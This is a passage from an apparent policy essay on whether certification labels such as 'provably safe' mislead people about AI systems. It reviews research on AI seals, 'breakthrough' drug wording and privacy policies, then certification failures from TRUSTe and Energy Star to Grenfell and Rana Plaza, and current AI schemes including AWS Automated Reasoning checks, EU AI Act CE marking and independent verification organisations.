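Most people will see only a seal on an AI product, with no explanation of the method behind it. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people about such labels and then surveyed 302 others, chosen to match the census. The findings mostly favoured labels, which could communicate that an AI system was trustworthy. Interviewees thought labels could also make systems seem more transparent and fair. Labels were especially good at easing worries about privacy and data protection, but they couldn't address every concern.

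*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that the seals it tested generally did not affect how much participants trusted an AI system. Trust rose only among participants who trusted the institution that had issued the seal.

The two studies used different labels and asked different people, so they don't directly contradict each other. But the null result is a reason not to assume that any official-looking badge will persuade people. It also suggests that when a seal works, it does so by passing on the issuer's reputation. If so, a "provably safe" label from a distrusted company may achieve very little, however good the proof, while the same label from a respected regulator could give considerable empirical legitimacy to whoever chose the specification.

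Wischnewski and colleagues also found that participants understood verification seals the least but wanted verification the most. Of the findings on AI labels, this one comes closest to the worry about "provably safe". People may well demand a kind of assurance whose limits they can't describe. But wanting verification isn't a mistake in itself, since many people sensibly want their brakes inspected without knowing how an inspection works.

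Higher trust isn't evidence of over-reading either, because a label can justify some added trust. Suppose a hiring system carries a label for good data protection, and the certifier has checked this properly. An applicant who becomes more willing to upload her CV has understood the label correctly. If she also concludes that the system treats men and women alike, she has over-read it. A rating of overall trust combines these two reactions. Researchers could separate them by comparing what people believe with what the certificate covers.

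### Drugs called "breakthrough"

Researchers have made this comparison for an American drug label. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can designate a drug a "breakthrough" to speed up its development if the drug is meant for a serious illness and seems to improve on existing treatments. According to Live Science, the term doesn't necessarily mean that the drug works or will help patients live longer. Like "provably safe", it has a narrow official meaning and a much stronger everyday one.

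*A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language* (Krishnamurti, Woloshin and colleagues, 2015) gave American adults one of five short descriptions of a lung cancer drug. The trial's registration, *FDA "Breakthrough Drugs"*, lists 458 participants, although press reports put the number at about 600. According to The Rheumatologist, the first description gave only the facts: tumours shrank in about half of the patients, the effect lasted seven months, and the side effects included nausea and vomiting. The second added "promising", and the third added "breakthrough". The last two kept "breakthrough" but also explained that approval depended on further trials.

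Researchers gave everyone the same facts about a drug, but randomly assigned some people a description that also used the word "breakthrough" or "promising." About 25% of those people thought the drug was very effective, compared with 11% of those who read only the facts. Fierce Pharma reports that up to 60% also called the evidence strong, compared with 43%. Random assignment means that the added word caused these differences.

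The clearest sign of over-reading is that 31% of those who read the "breakthrough" description believed the drug was proven to save lives, though nothing in the description supported this. Consultant360 reports that the figure was 10% to 16% in the two groups that also read an explanation, which is about a half to two-thirds lower. By contrast, the English translations of Siu and colleagues' specifications made no significant difference. Perhaps learning that a word means less than you thought is easier than finding a fault in a rule.

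Finally, participants chose between two drugs for a life-threatening condition, one called a "breakthrough" and one that met the criteria for a breakthrough but was not called one. LabMedica reports that 92% chose the first. Some may have thought the official title made it the safer choice, which is understandable. But if a word matters this much when both drugs meet the same standard, an AI developer has a strong incentive to put the word "provably" on its product.

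This is probably the best evidence that audiences read too much into official terms, but it has limits. "Breakthrough" is a compliment in everyday English, so the finding may not apply to "provably", which may strike people as technical or evasive. The researchers also didn't ask whether anyone wondered who had set the FDA's criteria.

### What people think a privacy policy promises

A website's privacy policy describes what the owner does with visitors' data, and many policies state that the owner shares the data with other companies or sells it. *Persistent Misperceptions* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2018) brought together six American surveys on what people think it means for a site to have such a policy. Respondents usually had to judge whether it was true or false that a site with a privacy policy won't share their information with other companies without their permission, and the correct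 answer was "false".

Turow, Lelkes and colleagues asked 2,014 people the same question in 2022 (*Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, 2023). This time 33% answered true, 44% answered false and 23% didn't know. The table leaves out people who gave no answer so that these results can be compared with the earlier surveys.

| Year | People who answered | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
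| 2003 | 1,155 | 59% |
| 2005 | 1,257 | 71% |
| 2009 | 842 | 73% |
| 2012 | 1,228 | 65% |
| 2014 | 1,034 | 54% |
| 2015 | 1,399 | 63% |
| 2022 | about 1,550 | 43% |

The surveys in 2003 and 2014 worded the question differently, so their lower figures may not mean much. The fall after 2015 is larger, but some of it may be due to method, since the 2022 survey was mostly online and those in 2009, 2012 and 2015 were by telephone. The 2023 report gives a figure of 56% wrong, but this includes people who admitted that they didn't know and so had not misread anything. Even so, a third of the people in the latest survey believed in a promise that many websites never made, more than 20 years after such policies became common.

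Joseph Turow, who led most of these surveys, told the Pew Research Center that many people "simply look at the label" and assume that anything called a privacy policy protects their privacy. They took the existence of a document for a promise about its contents, which is a slightly different mistake from the one about breakthrough drugs. Someone who hears that an AI system "meets its safety specification" could easily make the same mistake and assume that the specification is strict.

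### Do people who misread a label ask fewer questions?

The surveys also contain the closest thing to evidence on scrutiny. In both 2009 and 2012, 62% of respondents who misunderstood the term "privacy policy" agreed that existing laws and company practices gave consumers' privacy a reasonable level of protection. Among those who understood the term, 44% agreed in 2009 and 40% in 2012.

This is the pattern we would expect if misreading a label made people less likely to demand better rules, but the surveys can't show that it did. Some people may assume the best about privacy policies and see no need for new laws because they trust companies. Turow and colleagues treat the finding as an association and suggest that the misunderstanding "may affect" how people act as citizens.

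People in the 2022 survey knew very little about how companies handle their data, but most still objected to the arrangement. When given 17 true-or-false statements, 77% of respondents got nine or fewer right. Yet 79% said it was urgent for Congress to regulate companies' use of personal information, and only 14% believed that companies could be trusted to act in their best interests.

People can also go along with what companies do without accepting it. Turow and colleagues offered participants an imaginary deal in which a supermarket gave them discounts in return for personal data, and 47% said yes. Of those who said yes, 81% fell into a group the researchers called "resigned", meaning that they wanted control over what marketers learn about them but had come to believe they had little. Only half of those who said yes agreed with the idea of trading data for benefits.

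This matters for the claim about unearned legitimacy because a developer might cite people's continued use of an AI system labelled "provably safe" as proof that the public accepts its choice of risk limit, when many of them might only have concluded that they have no say. They would be going along with the developer's power without thinking it rightful, so it would lack even empirical legitimacy. A survey would have to ask people directly whether the developer had the right to choose the limit, and none of these did.

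### How an experiment could measure scrutiny

The studies give fairly strong evidence that people read too much into some official words, and weaker evidence that mathematics has a similar effect. The evidence on scrutiny consists of one correlation from privacy surveys and one experiment that didn't use a label. A direct test wouldn't be difficult to run.

Researchers could describe a self-driving car that follows 39.1 metres behind the car in front. They could tell one group that the manufacturer had tested the distance, a second that it was provably safe, and a third that it was provably safe as long as the car in front braked at no more than 8 m/s², a limit chosen by the manufacturer. Everyone would then get a list of ten short documents and time to read only two before voting on whether a regulator should approve the car. One document would explain who chose the assumptions and what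 would happen if they were wrong. The researchers would count how many people opened it.

If 30% of the first group opened this document and the words "provably safe" cut that to 20%, the researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The three groups would total about 870 people, fewer than took part in *What Are the Chances?* If more people opened the document in the second group than in the first, that would support Dalrymple and colleagues' view that a formal guarantee draws attention to its assumptions. The third group would show whether a more honest label helps.

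The experiment would be more convincing if the researchers repeated it with regulators, journalists and professional auditors. Customers may never read a specification, whatever the label says, and a label would do more damage if it made auditors less curious.

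## The record of certification marks in other industries

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment, but shoppers, builders and investors have relied on certification marks for decades, and some marks have failed badly enough for officials to investigate. The officials' findings help show what each mark covered, who doubted the standard behind it, and how long it took anyone to act on those doubts.

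### Who checks, and who pays

A certification mark is a sign, controlled by a certifier, that a product meets the certifier's standard. For an electric kettle, a committee might write a standard for the insulation, and an assessor would check the kettle against it. An accreditor, often a public body, would check that the assessor was competent. The manufacturer usually pays for all this. Buyers look for the mark because they can't test the insulation themselves.

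Manufacturers sometimes assess their own products. Many products need a CE mark to be sold in the European Economic Area, and high-risk AI systems will need one too. The mark is the manufacturer's statement that the product complies with the relevant European laws. For riskier products, such as lifts and many medical devices, an outside body usually has to take part in the assessment. For most others, the manufacturer does its own assessment, keeps a technical file and signs a declaration, and nobody outside the company has to check the product before it goes on sale. It is a crime to put the mark on a product that doesn't comply.

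Germany's voluntary GS mark (*geprüfte Sicherheit*, or "tested safety") requires a state-approved independent laboratory to test the product. A kettle can carry both the GS and CE marks, and a shopper could easily assume they mean much the same thing. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, has warned people not to treat the CE mark as a safety mark.

Certification marks fail in two main ways. Sometimes the certificate is false or nobody has checked it properly. In other cases the product meets the standard, but the standard leaves out something people assumed it covered. A sound proof protects well against false certificates but not against gaps in the standard, so incomplete standards are the closer parallel to "provably safe" AI. Several of the best-known scandals involve both problems.

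### A privacy seal that bad websites were more likely to have

TRUSTe, a company in San Francisco, sold privacy seals to websites. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared TRUSTe's customers with about half a million other popular sites. He measured trustworthiness with data from SiteAdvisor, a firm whose software visited websites, signed up for their emails and installed their programs to see what happened. The table also shows his results for BBBOnLine, a rival seal with a stricter application process.

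| | TRUSTe seal | No TRUSTe seal | BBBOnLine seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy sites | 874 | 515,309 | 284 |
| Untrustworthy sites | 50 | 13,148 | 3 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

A seal should make a visitor more confident only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal. Edelman thinks this happened because the seal was easy to get and sites with something to hide had the most to gain from it. The difference remained when he controlled for the sites' popularity, and when he looked only at sites that offered downloads or asked for email addresses.

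TRUSTe had little reason to be strict, because it charged sites up to $7,999 a year and lost revenue when it turned one away. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything.

In a blog post, TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusions of an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every site that succeeded had to make changes first. Both claims could be true even if the certified sites were no better than average.

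A more serious difficulty is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe judged sites by different criteria. TRUSTe's rules didn't limit how many emails a site could send or what software it could offer. One certified site that promised "free" gifts generated 485 emails a week to a test address, and its privacy policy allowed it to share addresses with others. It may well have complied with TRUSTe's rules. Some of Edelman's findings therefore probably reflect a gap in the standard that many visitors would not have expected from a trust seal. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

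Evidence of poor checking came later, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, alleged that TRUSTe had failed to carry out promised annual reviews more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled the charges (The Register, 2014, *Online privacy firm coughs $200k to settle 'deception' charges*). The FTC said at the time that "seals and certifications are persuasive to consumers" (Bailey, 2014, *Feds say Web privacy firm deceived consumers*). Edelman cites some support for this from a study of price-comparison sites, where merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers.

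TRUSTe's seal also helped persuade a regulator, not only the public, that companies could be left to set their own privacy rules. In 1999, the FTC endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy. According to Edelman, the companies that founded TRUSTe had wanted this outcome. This is close to the worry about unearned legitimacy, in the empirical sense that the regulator accepted the arrangement. But the FTC might have decided against regulation anyway, since many American officials at the time were reluctant to regulate the internet.

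When failures drew scrutiny, it focused mainly on how certifiers checked companies. The FTC (2015) announced a final order that forbids TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process, its corporate status or which companies participate. Those terms would not have stopped TRUSTe from certifying the site that sent 485 emails a week.

BBBOnLine's better result in the table is based on three untrustworthy sites. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, those with its seal were slightly less trustworthy. Neither result was statistically significant. BBBOnLine was also slow to process applications, had issued only 631 certificates, and eventually closed its privacy programme to new applicants, which suggests that careful certifiers may struggle to compete with less careful ones.

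### The petrol-powered alarm clock

Energy Star is an American government label for products that use less energy than similar models. In 2009, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested how easily they could get the label. They invented four companies and 20 products, and submitted the products with made-up energy figures. Energy Star approved 15 of the products, rejected two and had not answered about the other three when the investigation ended (GAO, *Energy Star Program*, 2010).

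One of the approved products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Another was an air cleaner, pictured on the fake company's website as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips stuck to it. A computer monitor was approved in 30 minutes. Officials questioned a dehumidifier's efficiency figure because it seemed too high, but accepted an email from the manufacturer confirming it.

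Only four of the 20 products needed independent verification. Officials' checks with the outside laboratory or trade registry stopped two of them, a light bulb and a fan, but the air cleaner got through because officials took the company's word that it met the safety standard.

The alarm clock was a different kind of mistake. The online system checked the energy figures on the form against the label's criteria, and the figures met them. Officials admitted that probably nobody had read the description. A proof checker could fail in the same way if a developer gave it a false description of a car's brakes.

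GAO didn't determine how many real products carried the label wrongly. Officials said they also tested some products already on sale and that companies reported each other's false claims. But buyers clearly relied on the label. Real companies saw one of the fake firms on Energy Star's website and asked to place large regular orders for its power adapters.

People still questioned the Energy Star label. The Environmental Protection Agency's own inspector general reported in 2007 that there was no evidence that self-certification worked. In 2008, *Consumer Reports* complained that the standard itself had lax requirements and test methods that lagged behind the technology. Before GAO published its results, the agency had already planned to require independent testing, and Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* reported that the programme was then revising its standards and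 its certification process.

Congress had strong reasons to pay attention to Energy Star's critics. Nearly $300 million of public money was about to be spent on rebates for appliances with the label, and the critics were auditors and product testers who examine such programmes professionally. Most people who bought a labelled fridge would not have known which test it had passed.

### Triple-A

Credit-rating agencies certify how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of mortgages and sold securities that entitled investors to a share of the payments. The safest securities were paid first and took losses last, so they could earn the top rating, triple-A, even if many of the mortgages were risky. The bank selling the securities chose the agency and paid it.

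The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's, one of the largest credit rating agencies, rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities triple-A between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it had rated triple-A in 2006. The commission concluded that having issuers pay for ratings had seriously undermined them, and that Moody's had kept using outdated models.

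Even an honest agency could have gone wrong by relying on the models. Suppose a security is backed by 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and loses money only if more than 15 of them default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 27,000. But suppose there is a 10% chance of a housing slump, and each mortgage has a 23% chance of default in a slump and a 3% chance otherwise. The average chance of default is still 5%, but the chance of a loss rises to about 1 in 10, because a slump causes many borrowers to default together.

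Even a valid proof of the 1 in 27,000 figure would rely on a world model that is wrong for a country where house prices might fall everywhere at once.

Ratings may also have replaced scrutiny more than the other marks did, because American regulators had written them into the rules on what banks and some investment funds could hold. Investors could satisfy those rules by buying highly rated securities, without assessing the agency's model. After the crisis, Congress told regulators to remove these references, but issuers still pay for most ratings.

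### What "Class 0" measured

On 14 June 2017, fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London. A recent refurbishment had covered the concrete tower in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. According to Housing Today's *Construction’s day of reckoning as Grenfell Inquiry finds severe failings across industry*, the public inquiry blamed the 72 deaths on a combination of decades of government failure, a slapdash construction industry and dishonest manufacturers.

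The law required external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire" and left the details to government guidance. For buildings more than 18 metres tall, one way to comply was to use panels with a surface rated Class 0. The guidance called this the highest national rating for lining materials, and defined it in a section headed "Internal linings".

A product could earn the rating if the material, or the surface of a composite product, was made entirely of materials of "limited combustibility", meaning roughly that they hardly burned even in a furnace. Otherwise, the product had to do well enough in two fire tests, which the Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024) describes in detail.

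One of these tests measured how much heat a product gave off. A technician fixed a sample 225 millimetres square to the front of a small combustion chamber, heated its front face for 20 minutes, and compared the temperature in the chimney with the result for a board that doesn't burn. The sample's edges were covered. In panels like those at Grenfell, the aluminium could shield the polyethylene from the flames, and the plastic could melt and flow away without catching fire. The other test measured how far flames spread sideways across a product's surface in ten minutes, again with the edges covered.

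Both tests were designed mainly for the walls and ceilings of rooms. They couldn't show what would happen when flames climbed the outside of a tower and got behind the panels. Britain did have a test for that, in which technicians built a wall at least eight metres high and lit a large stack of timber at its base. But builders who relied on Class 0 didn't have to use that test.

A panel could therefore legitimately be rated Class 0 and still help fire spread up a building. In Hatfield-Dodds's terms, the desired property was a wall that resisted the spread of fire, and Class 0 was only a specification meant to secure it. The tests also relied on a model of the world, a fire growing inside a room, that didn't match how the panels were used.

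Reports on the heat test had to state that the result was not meant to be the only basis for judging a product's fire hazard. The guidance also noted that no British Standard test identified Class 0 as a classification. But these caveats didn't always reach the people who relied on the rating, and some experts misunderstood the rating.

In 2014, a man named Roper asked LABC, a body representing council building inspectors, why it had certified an insulation board called K15 for tall buildings. According to the trade magazine Inside Housing, LABC's technical sales director replied that because the board was "described as Class 0", it "can be termed a material of limited combustibility" and so was suitable above 18 metres. He had the definition backwards. A material of limited combustibility qualifies for Class 0, but a product can also earn Class 0 through other tests without being of limited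 combustibility. Insulation inside the walls of tall buildings had to be of limited combustibility, which for most such insulation meant flaming for no more than ten seconds in a furnace at 750°C.

This is unusually direct evidence of over-reading, because a specialist made the mistake in writing and the written definition shows exactly where he went wrong. One reply doesn't establish how common the mistake was, but it does show that people who work with a standard professionally can still misunderstand it.

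### How the certificate reached Grenfell

Builders also relied on certificates from the British Board of Agrément, which began work in 1966 because building professionals found it hard to judge the many new products on the market. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, the board certified Arconic's cladding panels in January 2008. Arconic sent the certificate to the cladding contractor, Harley, on 23 April 2014 to support the panels' use at Grenfell. The inquiry records that Harley passed it on to the main contractor and the architects.

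Two months before Arconic sent the certificate, its UK sales manager had learned that nobody should rely on the European fire rating in it. According to Inside Housing, the inquiry found that she kept using the certificate to win sales and had "wittingly or unwittingly" supported the company's deliberate strategy to sell the panels on false claims. A sound proof that buyers could check for themselves might have prevented some of this, but it would not have made Class 0 a better test of a tower's outside walls.

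The standard also contained choices that people could reasonably dispute. In the 1960s, a government advisory committee thought that requiring non-combustible external walls was sometimes too strict, when builders wanted to use new materials such as plastics. Ministers later wanted as much self-regulation and as little government interference as possible. Relaxing the rules could make building cheaper and more inventive, but residents bore much of the risk. Class 0 is therefore a better parallel to a disputed limit on deaths than most of the software bugs.

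Some evidence suggests that the rating system reduced scrutiny. When London's byelaws first referred to the British fire-test standard in 1938, a product that met it could be used "without further inquiry". Sparing people from investigating every panel from scratch is an ordinary benefit of certification. But the Inquiry also found that reviewing the tests came to seem less urgent after 1985, when the law stopped requiring them. A manufacturer whose product failed could look for another way to show compliance, so it had less reason to press for a better test.

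But critics did question the standard. In December 1999, a parliamentary committee recommended replacing the existing requirements for cladding with the new large-scale test. In 2001, panels with polyethylene cores burned violently in such a test, commissioned by the government, but the department responsible neither warned the industry nor published the results. Officials heard repeatedly that Class 0 was unsuitable, and by 2016 the department was well aware of the dangers of combustible cladding, but Class 0 stayed in the guidance until after the fire.

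For nearly 18 years, the main problem was that people who knew about the weakness couldn't make the government act. The rating may have made inaction easier, because builders could keep complying with the guidance, but the Inquiry places much of the blame on the officials who ignored the warnings. After the fire, the government banned panels with unmodified polyethylene cores from the outside walls of all buildings and restricted the materials allowed in the walls of tall ones.

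### The audits at Rana Plaza

Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka in Bangladesh that housed several clothing factories, collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Auditors had visited two of the factories under a code from the Business Social Compliance Initiative, an association of mainly European retailers. Such "social audits" cover matters like wages, working hours and child labour. They didn't include an engineer's assessment of the structure, and after the collapse the association said that it relied on the local authorities to check building safety.

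This case is a clearer example of a gap in the standard than Grenfell, because every answer on an audit form could have been accurate while the building was close to collapse. It is weaker evidence that people read too much into certification, because we don't know how many retailers or shoppers thought a social audit covered the building. The workers weren't reassured. They saw large cracks the day before the collapse, and many went back inside because managers told them to and they feared losing their pay.

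Here too, critics had wanted a broader standard than the audits used. Before the disaster, unions had been asking clothing companies to sign a binding agreement on fire and building safety, but only two had done so. The deaths led dozens of companies to sign a similar agreement, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, within weeks of the collapse. It sent engineers into well over 1,000 factories to check the structure, wiring and fire protection, and published what they found.

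### Restaurant grades and an experiment with auditors

Certification can also work well, though its most famous success is less certain than it once seemed. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade: A for an inspection score of at least 90 out of 100, B for 80 to 89 and C for 70 to 79. The inspectors worked for the county, so restaurants couldn't choose a more lenient one. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hygiene scores improved, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%.

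Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader challenged the last of these findings in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). Using more extensive hospital data, they found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before the grades were introduced, so admissions would have fallen afterwards anyway. The same method showed an apparent benefit in other southern Californian counties that hadn't changed their grading.

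The challenge concerns illness, so it doesn't show that customers ignored the grades or that kitchens stayed dirty. But higher scores alone are weaker evidence of safer food. Restaurants may have concentrated on whatever earned points, and inspectors may have hesitated to deny an A to a restaurant that scored 89.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives stronger evidence that better checking can help. Industrial plants there had to get private auditors to measure their pollution, and chose and paid the auditors themselves. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some of the plants, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied with the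 limits, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The improvement came without any change to the pollution limits. Better auditors made it more likely that a plant's certificate was true, just as a sound proof makes it more likely that an AI system's "provably safe" label is true. People living near the plants might still have thought the limits too lax, and more accurate certificates would not have given them a say in what the limits were.

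## Certification of AI systems in practice: who writes the standard

Companies, standards bodies and governments have begun to certify AI systems. The people those systems affect may have as little say in setting the limits as the neighbours of Gujarat's factories. Of the four schemes in the table, only Amazon's relies on formal proof.

| Scheme | How it checks | Who decides what is good enough |
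|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks | Formal proof, once a language model has put the text into logic | The business that buys the product |
| CE marking under the EU's AI Act | Documents and tests, usually the maker's own | Standards committees and, where they leave gaps, the maker |
| California's independent verification organisations | Voluntary audits and tests | Largely the auditors |
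| New York City's audits of hiring tools | A calculation by an outside auditor | Nobody, since the law sets no pass mark |

### Proof against a policy the customer wrote

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells companies a product called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares their chatbots' answers with a set of written rules, such as a bank's conditions for granting a mortgage. AWS's announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), advertises "mathematically rigorous guarantees". A longer AWS post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), offers "provable assurance" in detecting hallucinations, which are false statements made up by language models. It also quotes an executive at the consulting firm PwC, who calls the product "a breakthrough in responsible AI".

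The bank begins by uploading its lending policy. Software extracts rules from the document and defines variables, such as the applicant's credit score and down payment. When the chatbot answers a customer, a language model translates the exchange into those variables, and a logic program tests the result. Call the bank's rules R, the facts the customer has given F, and the chatbot's claim C. The three main results are:

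- Valid: R and F cannot both be true if C is false, so the claim follows from the policy.
- Invalid: R, F and C cannot all be true, so the claim contradicts the policy.
- Satisfiable: C could be true or false, depending on something the customer hasn't mentioned.

Suppose the bank lends to anyone with a credit score of at least 680 and a down payment of at least 10%, and to nobody else. A customer has a score of 650 and a 20% down payment. If the chatbot tells her she doesn't qualify, the answer is valid, but it would be invalid if the bank lowered its cut-off to 640. Neither proof would show whether 680 was a reasonable cut-off.

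AWS is open about who chooses the cut-off. Its earlier post, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), describes the policies as "specifications" that "domain experts" build. The bank therefore has little excuse for thinking that the 680 cut-off came from mathematics. Its customers might think so if the chatbot told them its answer was mathematically verified, but AWS writes its posts for businesses, so they give no evidence either way.

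According to AWS's technical documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a valid result covers only what the policy's variables capture. If a school's policy has no variable for whether a doctor's note is genuine, the checks might approve a student's claim that a fake note lets him hand in homework late. The checks only report their findings, so the business still has to decide whether to send the answer.

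Accuracy also depends on how well a language model translates ordinary English into logic, which is probably why AWS gives an accuracy figure of "up to 99%" for a product built on proof. Even if the checks were 99% accurate on every kind of answer, a chatbot that gave 100,000 answers a month would get about 1,000 wrong verdicts, many of which might be sound proofs about mistranslated sentences.

AWS drew more attention to the policies themselves in June 2026, when it announced new tools for improving them and told customers that the quality of the results depends on how well they define their policy (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). This is modest evidence against the claim that a proof makes people stop looking at the specification. But the tools seem to help customers make the formal rules match what they meant, so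 a bank that meant 680 would find nothing to correct.

HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with Automated Reasoning checks* (2025) warns that automated reasoning "isn't suitable for subjective decisions that require human judgment". AWS nevertheless recommends its product for mortgage approvals, insurance eligibility and employee benefits. The advice is consistent only because someone at the bank makes the judgement and writes it down as a number before the checks run.

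### What a CE mark will mean

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires a CE mark on high-risk AI systems but not a formal proof. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, lending, education and policing, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. According to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, the EU has moved the deadline for systems used in areas such as hiring and policing from August 2026 to December 2027. The deadline for AI in regulated products is August 2028.

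The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act leaves most of these terms open. For example, it requires that somebody judge the remaining risks "acceptable" but sets no numerical limit.

Much of the detail will come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, any maker that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity. Regulators must assume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. A maker may demonstrate compliance another way, but it must build its own case. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius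 argued that the real rule-making would probably happen in the standards.

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants will assess its own product, as most makers of CE-marked goods do. Biometric systems, such as those that identify people from a distance, face stricter rules, but a maker that fully applies harmonised standards may still choose to assess them itself. Following the standard can therefore replace an outside inspection, so it matters more that somebody examines the standard.

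Two private associations of national standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting the standards through a joint committee. *Bias Baked In* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, examined 143 of the committee's members. More than half came from companies or consultancies and fewer than one in ten from civil society. Consumer groups and trade unions can comment on drafts, but only the national bodies can vote.

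The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. The committee missed that date, and its first draft for public comment, on quality management, came out only in October 2025. CEN and CENELEC then hoped to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. The delay was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to postpone the duties. If the committee meets that later target, companies will have about a year to apply the standards before December 2027.

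### Acceptable to whom

In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt criticise the thinking behind the mark, arguing that the Act conflates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. A benefits office might accept a fraud detector that flags 2% of honest claimants because the system recovers a lot of money. But a claimant's trust may depend more on how the office has treated her before and whether she can appeal. After reviewing research on trust in public-sector AI, Laux and his colleagues concluded that the EU might not create the trust it wants, and that people might trust the systems more or less than they deserve.

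The same researchers consider how standards committees will handle ideas such as fairness in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024). A committee could answer the ethical questions itself, but its technical debates tend to exclude the public, so its authority to do this would be doubtful. It could instead write down whatever people already agree on, which was the usual practice at one major standards body they studied. That would leave the disputed choices to AI developers and users. (They prefer a third approach, based on disclosure.)

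Suppose a standard requires makers of hiring software to pick a fairness measure, justify it and test against it. One maker could pick equal selection rates and another individual fairness. Both could get the CE mark, although a system can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Job applicants might reasonably assume that elected politicians had decided what fairness required. If so, the mark would give the maker's choice undeserved legitimacy. Nobody can yet measure whether this happens, because the duties haven't taken effect.

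There is still a good case for leaving detail to standards bodies. Parliaments can't write test methods for every kind of AI, and a committee can usually revise a standard faster than legislators can amend a law. The EU has regulated products such as toys and lifts this way for decades. The Commission also keeps some control, since it can refuse to recognise an inadequate standard and can write common specifications itself if the committees fail to deliver. The case is much stronger for deciding how to measure a system's error rate than for deciding how many errors people should put up with, because engineers know more than politicians about measurement but have no special authority on what people should tolerate.

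Certifiers are already offering AI assessments before the standards are finished. In October 2026, the British Standards Institution (BSI) launched three schemes, all based on testing or review. One follows the Act's procedure for high-risk biometric systems, but BSI is still seeking the official status it needs to issue formal certificates, so for now it can only help companies prepare. Another tests whether finished chatbots and summarising tools perform as intended. The third reviews how a company manages a product's risks and awards a "BSI Mark of Trust" for passing, though that name suggests much more than a review of risk management.

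Biometric Update reports that BSI cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation validated them. BSI sells this kind of validation, so it has an interest in the result. The survey also measured only trust in general.

### Insulating the facts from politics

Fathom, an American non-profit, promotes a different arrangement in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Under this model, a government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses competing independent verification organisations (IVOs) to check whether AI systems achieve them. Developers volunteer for the checks in return for a "trusted signal" and greater legal clarity.

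Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed much of the theory behind the model. In Fortune, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued that AI labs should not "grade their own homework". They pointed out that the public knew about recent hacking failures at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies had disclosed them.

Freedman has also argued that IVOs could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. This division of labour is attractive because voters and politicians should have a say in how safe AI has to be, but ministers shouldn't decide whether a model scored 93% or 97% on a test. The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, calls the insulation "fanciful". He points out that vaccines are safe, but that hasn't protected them from politics.

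It is also hard to keep the value choices out of the tests. Fathom describes the builder, the tester and the standard-setter as three separate entities. But according to a handout on the Minnesota House of Representatives website, licensed IVOs "develop technical criteria", and in Fathom's *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast*, private certifiers also develop the detailed standards.

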